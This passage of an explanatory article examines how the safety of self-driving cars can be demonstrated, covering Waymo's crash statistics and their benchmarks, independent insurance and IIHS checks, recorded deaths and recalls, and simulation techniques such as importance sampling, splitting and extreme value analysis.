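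Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car, are even more common. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. Judging cars by it would give companies a reason to reduce disengagements instead of accidents, and drivers who come to trust an improving car may be slower to take over when they should.

### Accepting cars that may be slightly worse

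Kalra and Paddock mention that a regulator could instead use a non-inferiority test, which shows only that the car is at most a set margin worse than human drivers. With a margin of 10%, a car that is really 20% safer needs about 6 billion miles instead of 13 billion by the exact calculation. For a car exactly as safe as human drivers, the required mileage becomes finite, at about 60 billion miles.

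But a car almost 10% worse than human drivers would then meet the standard. If such cars did all the driving in the United States, there would be up to about 3,700 more road deaths a year than in 2025. Even with this looser standard, the 100 cars would need almost 300 years to prove that the safer car meets it.

### Releasing cars before the proof

Another response is to stop requiring proof of safety before release. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Kalra built with David Groves to compare release policies. In one scenario, cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average driver, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long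 run in all 500 scenarios, though not always in the first years.

The result depends on the assumption that cars improve with use. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all, so she thought the best policy probably lay between the two extremes. (Her husband had co-founded a company developing self-driving vehicles, which RAND disclosed and said had no influence on the work.)

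Kalra and Groves acknowledge that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. This is a serious problem for a policy of releasing cars that are 10% safer, because showing a 10% improvement takes 54 billion miles of driving. Before release, a regulator could not tell such a car from one that is 10% worse.

Wide use would accumulate the miles much faster. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so cars that did 1% of that driving would cover 54 billion miles in under 20 months. Human drivers doing the same amount of driving would cause about 360 deaths a year, and a car 10% worse would add about 36. If a car were twice as dangerous as human drivers, the difference would probably be detectable within 850 million miles, after about 18 deaths instead of nine. The harm from wrongly allowing wide use therefore depends on how quickly someone notices the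 extra deaths and can take the cars off the road.

Kalra and Paddock recommend combining road miles with other methods, including simulation, and expect some uncertainty to remain at release. They suggest pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share liability, and regulations with scheduled safety reviews so that the rules can change as evidence comes in. Under their proposal, part of the evidence of safety would be gathered after release, when passengers and other road users bear the risk of a mistake.

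## What robotaxi operating records establish

Kalra and Paddock expected part of the evidence on self-driving cars to come after release, and Waymo's operating record now provides some. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It has since expanded to the San Francisco area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and other cities. Its cars have had many crashes, but the company publishes both the crashes and its rider-only miles, those driven with no human driver. Anyone can therefore calculate its crash rates and compare them with those of human drivers in the same places.

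### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in those five areas. On its online safety hub, Waymo reports that they had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. A crash counts if the police report lists anyone involved as killed or incapacitated, whoever was at fault. These figures imply 3 such crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers.

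Three is a small count, so a fleet with the same underlying risk could easily have had one or seven. The exact 95% interval for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8. If human drivers would have had 58, the 95% interval for Waymo's reduction is 85% to 99%.

Earlier editions of the hub, to Waymo's cut-off in December 2025 and Waymo's cut-off in March 2026, imply the same count of three.

| Data to | Rider-only miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Reduction |
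|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 38 | 3 | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 95% |

In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove another 100 million miles without adding to its count of serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 20 more. Reporting delays may explain some of this difference, because Waymo has to request each police report and marks a crash as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by the time it publishes.

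Some cities have much less operating data than others. The serious crash counts in this table are calculated from the hub's rates.

| Area | Miles | Serious crashes: human drivers | Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles: human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 million | 33 | 2 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
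| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 6.44 | 0.81 |

The hub lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in the last three areas. Human drivers would have almost no chance of driving Waymo's Los Angeles miles without a serious crash, but about a 3% chance in Austin and a 15% chance in Atlanta. When Waymo (2026) announced in June that its cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, human drivers would have been expected to have only 1.2 over the same miles, and would have had none 30% of the time.

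Crashes with any reported injury are common enough to remove most of the doubt due to random variation. Waymo had about 183 of them, or 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 82% lower, and random variation could move that figure only between 79% and 85%. The human rate is a much larger source of uncertainty.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers in the counties where it operates by dividing the police-reported crashes in state records by official estimates of the miles people drive there. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which leaves out freeways. Three further choices also affect the result.

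NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human benchmark rate for these crashes by 0.68. It does not adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Those comparisons probably understate Waymo's advantage, because Waymo has to report all such crashes and human drivers do not.

Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for location, because downtown streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs and a taxi fleet spends more of its time downtown than the average driver does. The company weights the human crash rate in each small area by the miles its own cars drive there, so the benchmark changes as the service spreads. The San Francisco benchmark fell from 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in the March edition to 6.71 in the June edition, probably because more of the driving now takes place outside the city center.

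The third choice is whether to count crashes or the vehicles in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's rate is the number of its own cars in crashes divided by its own miles, so the matching human rate has to count every vehicle in every crash. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or about 1.8 per crash. Comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile therefore makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

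| Change to the benchmark | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.77 | 82% |
| Assume people report every injury crash | 2.56 | 74% |
| Assume they report only half | 5.13 | 87% |
| Count crashes instead of vehicles in crashes | 2.1 | 68% |
| Use the human rate for Phoenix, the safest area, everywhere | 1.95 | 66% |

None of these changes alone comes close to reversing the result. Making the second, fourth and fifth changes together cuts the reduction to about 10%, but doing so mismatches the units and ignores where the cars drive.

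Waymo has also changed what it counts in its own crash data. In October 2024 it began to include injuries of unknown severity, which raised its injury rate. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers after NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025. Under the new rules, a company must report a crash with damage below $1,000 if its own car hit something, but generally not if another vehicle hit the car. No human crash statistics follow the same rule.

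The hub leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records leave out vehicles that weren't touched too. This exclusion is harder to judge. For example, the hub does not count a crash from October 2025, when a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain.

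### Who has checked the figures

The method comes from three papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Scanlon and colleagues built the benchmarks in 2024, and Kusano and colleagues applied them to 7.1 million miles that year and to 56.7 million in 2025. All three papers passed peer review, but they are Waymo's own research, written partly by its employees.

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in a study led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims per mile than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. By the rule of three, having no injury claims over that distance shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one per 1.3 million miles. A follow-up over 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury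 claims. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on this research, and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, co-wrote the first paper.

The most independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by US car insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports its study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

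Human drivers would have had about 200 reportable crashes over those miles. Waymo's count was 64, which puts the reduction between 59% and 75% if chance is the only source of error. The researchers' judgment about which crashes people report adds more uncertainty. If they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they counted, the true reduction would be 36%.

The IIHS results vary by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the robotaxis drove few miles. Waymo's release notes give a possible reason for the smaller reduction in San Francisco. California police records miss an unusually large share of crashes that only damage property, so human drivers there look safer than they are. But the same gap should affect Los Angeles, where IIHS found 71% fewer crashes.

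IIHS still depends on Waymo for the mileage because companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not how far their cars drive. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the results show that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He also said the current data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Who hits whom

Understanding AI reviewed the 78 Waymo crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In 24, someone hit a Waymo from another direction, and in two, nothing touched the Waymo. Responsibility was mixed or unclear in the other four. In one of these, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. An earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious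 crashes were Waymo's fault*, covered 45 crashes and found three in which a passenger had opened a door into someone's path.

These reviews rely on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes, but the hub's totals by crash type are consistent with them. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, with 88 where human drivers would be expected to have 169. Each rear-end crash has one car in front and one behind, so in about half of the 169, the human driver would be the one hit. If nearly all of Waymo's 88 were cars hit from behind, its cars get rear-ended about as often as human drivers' cars.

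Comparisons based on fault require judgments about sudden stops, which may be legal and still make a rear-end crash more likely. Understanding AI found two crashes in which a Waymo may have braked for something that was not there. Counting every crash regardless of fault avoids these judgments.

### Deaths

The hub does not report deaths separately. Waymo says its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and Victor has said the same.

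Two people are known to have died in crashes involving a rider-only Waymo in the hub's areas up to June 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025, a fast-moving vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light. Shaban reports that the crash struck six vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The rider fell into the road, and a car in the next lane then hit the motorcycle.

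*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who calculated miles driven per death. Waymo had driven about 127 million miles at the time, with one death per 64 million miles. Americans drive about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo was worse than the average driver on this measure.

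The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it sets Waymo's crashes, counted per vehicle, against human deaths, counted per mile driven by everyone in traffic. When two human drivers collide and one dies, that death is spread over the miles of both cars, but when a human driver hits a Waymo and someone dies, the death is counted against Waymo's miles alone. Second, the number of deaths is very small. By June 2026 there had been no more known deaths in the hub's areas, so the same division gave one death per 136 million miles, which moved Waymo from worse than average to better.

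A fairer benchmark is how often human-driven vehicles are in fatal crashes. NHTSA's figure for 2025 is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Each fatal crash kills at least one person, so there were at most 1.10 fatal crashes over that distance. If fatal crashes involved an average of 1.8 vehicles, as crashes generally do, human drivers would be in at most about 2.0 fatal crashes per 100 million miles they drive. The true figure is probably lower, because many fatal crashes involve a single vehicle.

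| Period | Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | Miles | Rate per 100 million miles | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To late 2025 | 2 | 127 million | 1.6 | 0.19 to 5.7 |
| To June 2026 | 2 | 271 million | 0.74 | 0.09 to 2.7 |
| To early August 2026, all cities | 3 | about 290 million | 1.0 | 0.21 to 3.0 |

Even the generous benchmark of 2.0 lies well inside all three intervals. Human drivers at that rate would average 5.4 fatal crashes over 271 million miles, with a 10% chance of two or fewer. The record is compatible with a death rate a tenth of the human one and with a rate above it. Waymo's two fatal crashes would show a lower rate at 95% confidence only if the benchmark were above 2.3. The national figure also includes freeways, trucks and rural roads, so it matches city taxis poorly. Waymo has published a benchmark for fatal crashes in its own areas, but it says the comparison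 is not yet significant.

The last row adds a crash in Dallas, which the hub does not cover. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car struck a man there in August and that he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. The mileage is an estimate based on Waymo's rate of about 4 million miles a week. Ending a record just after a death also makes the rate look higher than it would if the end date were chosen in advance.

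None of the accounts blames the Waymo for these deaths, so one could argue that Waymo's cars have caused no fatal crashes. Even then, 271 million miles without one gives an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles. Human drivers cause at most 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so the record would barely be enough to show that the cars are no worse than people.

The 95% drop in serious crashes does not establish a lower death rate. The hub's category includes deaths, and both fatal crashes appear to meet its rules, so two of Waymo's three serious crashes were probably fatal. Among human drivers in the same areas, at most about one in ten serious crashes is fatal, if the national estimate of 2.0 applies there. At one in ten, two or more of three serious crashes would be fatal about 3% of the time. Three crashes are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern is plausible because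 a careful car can avoid most of the crashes it might cause, and those that remain include crashes in which another vehicle hits it at high speed. The reduction in deaths may be smaller than the reduction in serious injuries.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison of deaths would take about 2 billion miles. That is close to the 1.8 billion needed to show an improvement if a car is twice as safe as human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 2 billion in a little over eight years, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing. A car 80% safer than human drivers would need 578 million miles, which Waymo would reach in about a year and a half.

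More serious cases have come in since June. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes a driver in Los Angeles who hit a pedestrian in July and then swerved into a Waymo. Wong's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (2026) reports a November crash involving two Waymos that left one person with life-threatening injuries. If that person died, the record would gain one death and one fatal crash. Because the hub's rate is per vehicle, it would count two vehicles in a fatal crash if both Waymos were in traffic and something hit each of them.

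### Software updates and new cities

Koopman and Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, object that the record mixes many versions of the software. Koopman suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo answers that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, that researchers routinely group versions when they study other safety features, and that it tests each release before use.

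For some outcomes, Waymo's fleet is now large enough to restart the count with each new software version, as Koopman asks. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles in Waymo's areas, so 14 million miles without one would show, at 95% confidence, that a new version has a lower rate. The fleet currently drives that far in three and a half weeks. A large deterioration would show up even sooner in injury crashes. But if the count restarted with each version, there would never be enough evidence about deaths.

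Waymo's injury rates have stayed fairly consistent so far as it has moved to new cities. They range from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas, while human drivers' rates differ more than threefold between the same areas. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, told the company that the consistency across locations supports its conclusions. But none of the five areas has much snow, and the hub covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways. Liu considers it unfair to compare cars that mostly drive at 35 miles an hour or less with human drivers in general. That objection weakens the comparison with national death rates more than the hub's comparisons, which exclude freeways for both Waymo and human drivers.

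### Remote helpers, school buses and recalls

When a Waymo car encounters a situation its software cannot interpret, it can request help from a human assistant at a remote center. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, argues that safety claims mean little without information about this help. Waymo replies that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found its program in line with the industry's best practices. The crash record reflects the combined performance of the cars and their assistants, so it would not carry over to a service with fewer assistants per car. Waymo's critics complain that nobody outside the company knows the current ratio.

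Remote assistants can also make mistakes. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarizes the National Transportation Safety Board's first findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether the signals were active. The assistant said no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, so the incident does not appear in the crash rates.

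Waymo had recalled its cars the month before for driving past stopped school buses, and Austin's school district had reported several cases since the start of the school year. Only encounters with stopped school buses test this behavior, and Waymo does not publish how many its cars have had. The 271 million miles therefore give no bound on the chance that a Waymo will pass the next stopped school bus, or that a child will be crossing when it does.

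On 23 January, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a girl who had run into the road between cars near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before the impact, and that a human driver would have hit her at a higher speed. NHTSA (2026) also opened an investigation into this case, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. In June, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported another recall, after Waymos had driven past closed ramps into construction sites.

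Such recalls cover thousands of cars at once, and the cars can also fail together. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections. Miles driven by different cars are not statistically independent when one fault can affect the whole fleet on the same day, so a fleet could have many crashes at once after years of good safety figures.

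### Which human drivers?

The average driver in the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo defends the choice because its cars replace existing traffic, and because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. A stricter comparison would shrink Waymo's advantage. But to match Waymo on serious crashes, the better drivers would have to be at least 6.6 times safer than average, even at the end of the 95% interval least favorable to Waymo. The one stricter comparison available, in the second Swiss Re study, uses human drivers in recent car models. Against them, Waymo's reduction fell only from 88% to 86% for property claims and from 92% to 90% for injury claims.

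Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody in the car, so there are fewer people to hurt than in an ordinary taxi. He would expect a robotaxi to cause only a third as much harm to its occupants for this reason alone. Empty seats may explain some of the drop in injuries, but they cannot explain Waymo's reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment, which is also 82%, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

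### Companies that publish less

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was once Waymo's main competitor. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car. The car stopped and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the event, and General Motors closed the service in December 2024. The detection rate is unknown when a company withholds details of such events.

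IIHS counted crashes that a person would have reported to the police. It found 50 for Cruise up to 2024, 10 for Zoox, and 89 for Waymo, including those with a supervising driver. Cruise and Zoox did not publish their mileage, so these counts cannot show which company's cars crash more often per mile. Baidu runs its robotaxis mainly in China, outside NHTSA's reporting rules, so the study does not include them.

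Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025, soon after it started a robotaxi service in Austin, and none between August and mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. Tesla redacts nearly all of the important details in its reports. Human drivers in the parts of Austin where Waymo operates have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so about 920,000 miles without one would show a lower rate, if Tesla's cars drove on similar streets. Showing a lower rate of serious crashes would take about 18 million miles without a serious crash. Without a mileage figure, nobody can tell whether several months without a reported injury reflect safe cars or very little driving.

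## Simulation and other ways to need fewer trials

A company with too few real miles can drive more of them in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody and thousands of tests can run at once. But if the simulated traffic is realistic, crashes are as rare there as on the road. To estimate a small probability p with a typical relative error of e, a tester needs about

runs = 1 / (p × e²)

Estimating the rate of a crash that happens on one trip in a million, with an error of 10%, takes 100 million runs by plain random simulation. At one run a second, that would take more than three years. Some statistical methods can give the same precision with a few thousand runs.

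### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous situations more common than they really are, then corrects for this when calculating the failure probability. Suppose a car crashes only when the vehicle ahead brakes hard and another vehicle cuts in at the same moment. Hard braking happens on 1 trip in 1,000 and a cut-in on 1 in 100, independently, and the car crashes on 1 in 10 trips that have both. The probability of a crash is one in a million per trip.

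The tester changes the simulated traffic so that each event happens in half of all runs. A quarter of the runs now have both, and the car crashes in 1 run in 40. Each simulated crash has to count for much less than a whole one, so the tester gives it a weight, which is the natural probability of the situation divided by its probability in the test:

weight = (1/1,000 ÷ 1/2) × (1/100 ÷ 1/2) = 1/25,000

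About 100 of 4,000 runs will end in a crash. The weights of those crashes add up to 100/25,000, or 0.004, and dividing by 4,000 gives an estimated crash probability of one in a million. A count of 100 typically varies by about 10%, so the estimate is as precise as one from 100 million ordinary runs.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) describes an early use of this method for self-driving cars, in which a computer search gradually adjusts how riskily the simulated drivers change lanes. The ideal adjustment would produce only crashes, in their natural proportions, and the resulting estimate would have no random error. But *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) points out that finding this adjustment requires knowing the probability the tester wants to estimate. Testers have to start from a guess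 about which situations are dangerous.

A wrong guess can go unnoticed. Suppose the car also has a fault that makes it crash on one in a million calm trips, with no braking and no cut-in, so the true rate is two in a million. Only about 1,000 of the 4,000 runs are calm, so the fault has a 99.9% chance of never appearing. The tester then reports one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. In the other 0.1% of tests, one calm crash appears with a weight of almost 4, and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 1,000. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many repetitions of the test, but here nearly every test gives about half the true rate.

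### Splitting

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of less rare ones. The tester needs a measure of how close each simulated trip came to a crash, such as the smallest gap between the car and anything else. Out of 1,000 trips, the tester keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps. If the largest gap among those 100 is 8 meters, the chance that a trip has a gap of 8 meters or less is about 1 in 10.

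The tester then copies the 100 trips and randomly varies the copies, for example by making another driver brake slightly later. The variations have to respect how common each behavior is in normal traffic, and the tester rejects any that widen the gap beyond 8 meters. Once there are 1,000 trips again, the closest 100 set the next level, perhaps 5 meters, and so on until the gap reaches zero. The crash probability is the product of the steps:

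P(crash) = P(gap < 8 m) × P(gap < 5 m, given gap < 8 m) × …

A probability of one in a million can be estimated in six steps of 1 in 10, using about 6,000 runs. If the varied copies were independent, the typical error would be about 23%. Ordinary simulation would need 18.5 million runs to match that. Estimating the probability of a crash 1,000 times rarer takes only three more steps. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. Engineers often call it subset simulation, and *Adaptive multilevel subset simulation with selective refinement* (2022) notes that the two methods are the same.

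In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha used splitting to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's open-source highway driver-assistance system. They estimated one failure in 1,250 miles, using about 100 times fewer simulations than usual. OpenPilot had already driven more than 10 million miles on public roads, which would have produced about 8,000 failures at that rate. Supervising drivers may have prevented most of the resulting crashes, but no published safety statistics were rigorous enough to confirm the estimate.

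Splitting depends on crashes giving some warning. Many software faults give none, so the method has no intermediate levels to use. Norden and colleagues also note that the number of samples limits how many kinds of failure the method discovers. If none of the first 1,000 trips is heading toward a particular kind of crash, the later steps may never find it.

### Extrapolating from near-crashes

Near-crashes on real roads can also support an estimate. A common measure of closeness is the time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. In a crash, it falls to zero. Extreme value theory, which people also use to predict events such as extreme floods, provides a family of curves for the rare end of such a distribution. If an encounter has a time to collision below a threshold u, the chance that it is a crash is

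R = (1 + ξ × u/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter σ sets how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer. The shape parameter ξ determines whether that decline speeds up (negative ξ) or slows down (positive ξ) as the distance approaches zero. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−u/σ).

A camera at a junction might record 100 encounters below 1.5 seconds. If the shape ξ is zero and encounters become ten times rarer with each half-second closer, σ is 0.217 seconds. The table shows how small changes in ξ affect the prediction when σ stays the same.

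| Shape ξ | Expected encounters below 1 second | Below 0.5 seconds | Chance that an encounter is a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7 | 0.2 | 1 in 125,000 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| +0.1 | 13 | 2 | 1 in 190 |

A sample of 100 encounters is too small to tell these three shapes apart reliably, but their crash rates differ by a factor of about 650. The method also assumes that the process is smooth enough to extend to levels nobody has observed (*Road safety of passing maneuvers*, 2018).

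The choice of how to measure closeness also significantly changes the result, according to *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017). Being one second from a collision is far more dangerous at highway speed than at walking pace. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026), which uses field data from Volvo cars, measures closeness by how hard a car would have to brake.

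Crash rates predicted from near-collisions have had mixed results when compared with actual crashes. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, extrapolated from near-collisions in 250,000 kilometers of field tests and found the predicted rate of rear-end collisions reasonable compared with crash statistics. Human drivers would have only about 0.3 reported crashes over that distance, so counting crashes would have given no useful estimate. According to *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, an early study by Songchitruksa and Tarko also had promising results, but Zheng and colleagues found relatively large errors for lane-change crashes on freeways.

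Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tried the method on simulated near-crashes in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They simulated five junctions in Leeds, England, where police had recorded 17 crashes in three years. One simulation used a standard rule-based traffic model with its default settings, and the other used a model that had learned from over 1,000 hours of real traffic. Predictions based on near-crashes in the second simulation fell within the 95% interval of the police record at all five junctions. The rule-based simulation gave no usable prediction at any of them.

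The fact that all five predictions fell inside their intervals is weaker evidence than it seems, because the intervals are wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen inside all five intervals. Liu and colleagues fitted a curve to each of five repeated simulations and averaged the predictions. When they combined the repeats before fitting, only three predictions fell inside their intervals, and the prediction for one junction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. They also simulated a morning rush hour and multiplied by all 8,760 hours in a year, which assumes rush-hour conditions all day and night.

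Crashes in the simulated traffic were a much worse guide to the actual crash rate. The simulation produced no crashes at three junctions. At the junction with the most recorded crashes, it produced 27 in five simulated hours, equivalent to 47,304 a year, compared with the actual 2.67. Liu and colleagues think the model's training data contained plenty of near-crashes but hardly any crashes.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

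Importance sampling is harder to use when traffic involves many vehicles making many decisions, because each unusual decision multiplies a run's weight by another ratio. If every simulated driver behaved a little strangely all the time, the weights would vary enormously and a few runs would dominate the estimate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues kept most of the traffic normal by training a neural network to choose the few moments when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. They deleted the uneventful moments, over 99% of the total, from the training data because the network could learn nothing from them. This table shows how many test drives they needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

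| Test | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m on a two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 25 km on a three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| A roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

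In the last two rows, a real car drove on an empty track and reacted to virtual vehicles. On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more common, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold because the crashes had very unequal weights.

Feng and colleagues checked their results against ordinary simulated traffic built from recorded driving. The trained traffic gave the same crash rate, and similar crash types and severities, within the precision of the test. They call the method unbiased in this sense, but it may not match crash rates on real roads. Their traffic included other vehicles and different road layouts but not, for example, changes in the weather. With only 156 test drives, the method is also unlikely to reveal a rare fault that the trained traffic does not provoke.

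### Comparing simulators with the road

If a simulator is gentler than reality, real failures do not appear and developers become too confident, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026). If it produces failures that would not happen on the road, developers waste time fixing them. A more realistic camera image does not show that the car will crash in the same situations in simulation as on the road. The paper reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Nearly all reported some form of measurement or validation, but only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as what the sensors detected and how the car then drove.

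*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared hundreds of matched tests in pure simulation, in two setups that mixed real and virtual elements, and in real-world driving. Outcomes varied less in pure simulation than in real driving because the simulated vehicle dynamics were too ideal.

Simulated people can also behave unrealistically. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, examined two existing programs that generate crashes for testing. Real drivers usually brake harder as a collision approaches, but the simulated drivers mostly kept accelerating. Peng and colleagues built a generator that draws on records of real crashes, and its crashes were closer to real ones in timing, braking and type. Some of that agreement is built in, because the generator receives official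 statistics on crash types as an input. Its scenarios also separated good driving programs from bad ones better than ordinary traffic did. Turning such results into a crash rate per mile would still require knowing how often each scenario occurs.

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes a stricter standard called statistical realism, under which simulated traffic must match real traffic in the rate, types and severity of crashes, in near misses, and in everyday behavior such as following distance. The crash rate is the hardest of these to check because doing so takes a great deal of real driving.

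Real and simulated runs can also be combined in one estimate. In *Sim2Val*, a study from NVIDIA, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same situations in both settings, measured how closely the results agreed, and used the difference to correct a much larger set of simulated runs. With plenty of simulated runs, the number of real ones needed is multiplied by about 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. In one experiment, 138 real samples gave an estimate as precise as 807 would have without simulation, which requires a correlation of at least 0.91. The method works for averages, such as how close a car typically comes to others. Luo and colleagues say that rare extremes are outside their focus.

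The same correction helps little with rare crashes. Suppose a developer compares 3,000 real trips with simulations of the same trips, and neither version has a crash. By the rule of three, the simulator could be missing real crashes on 1 trip in 1,000. Even if the simulator estimates a crash rate of one in a million, the bound on the real rate is still about 1 in 1,000. Reducing the possible gap to one in a million takes 3 million matched trips, which is as many real trips as it would take to demonstrate that rate without a simulator.

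### Errors that more runs do not reduce

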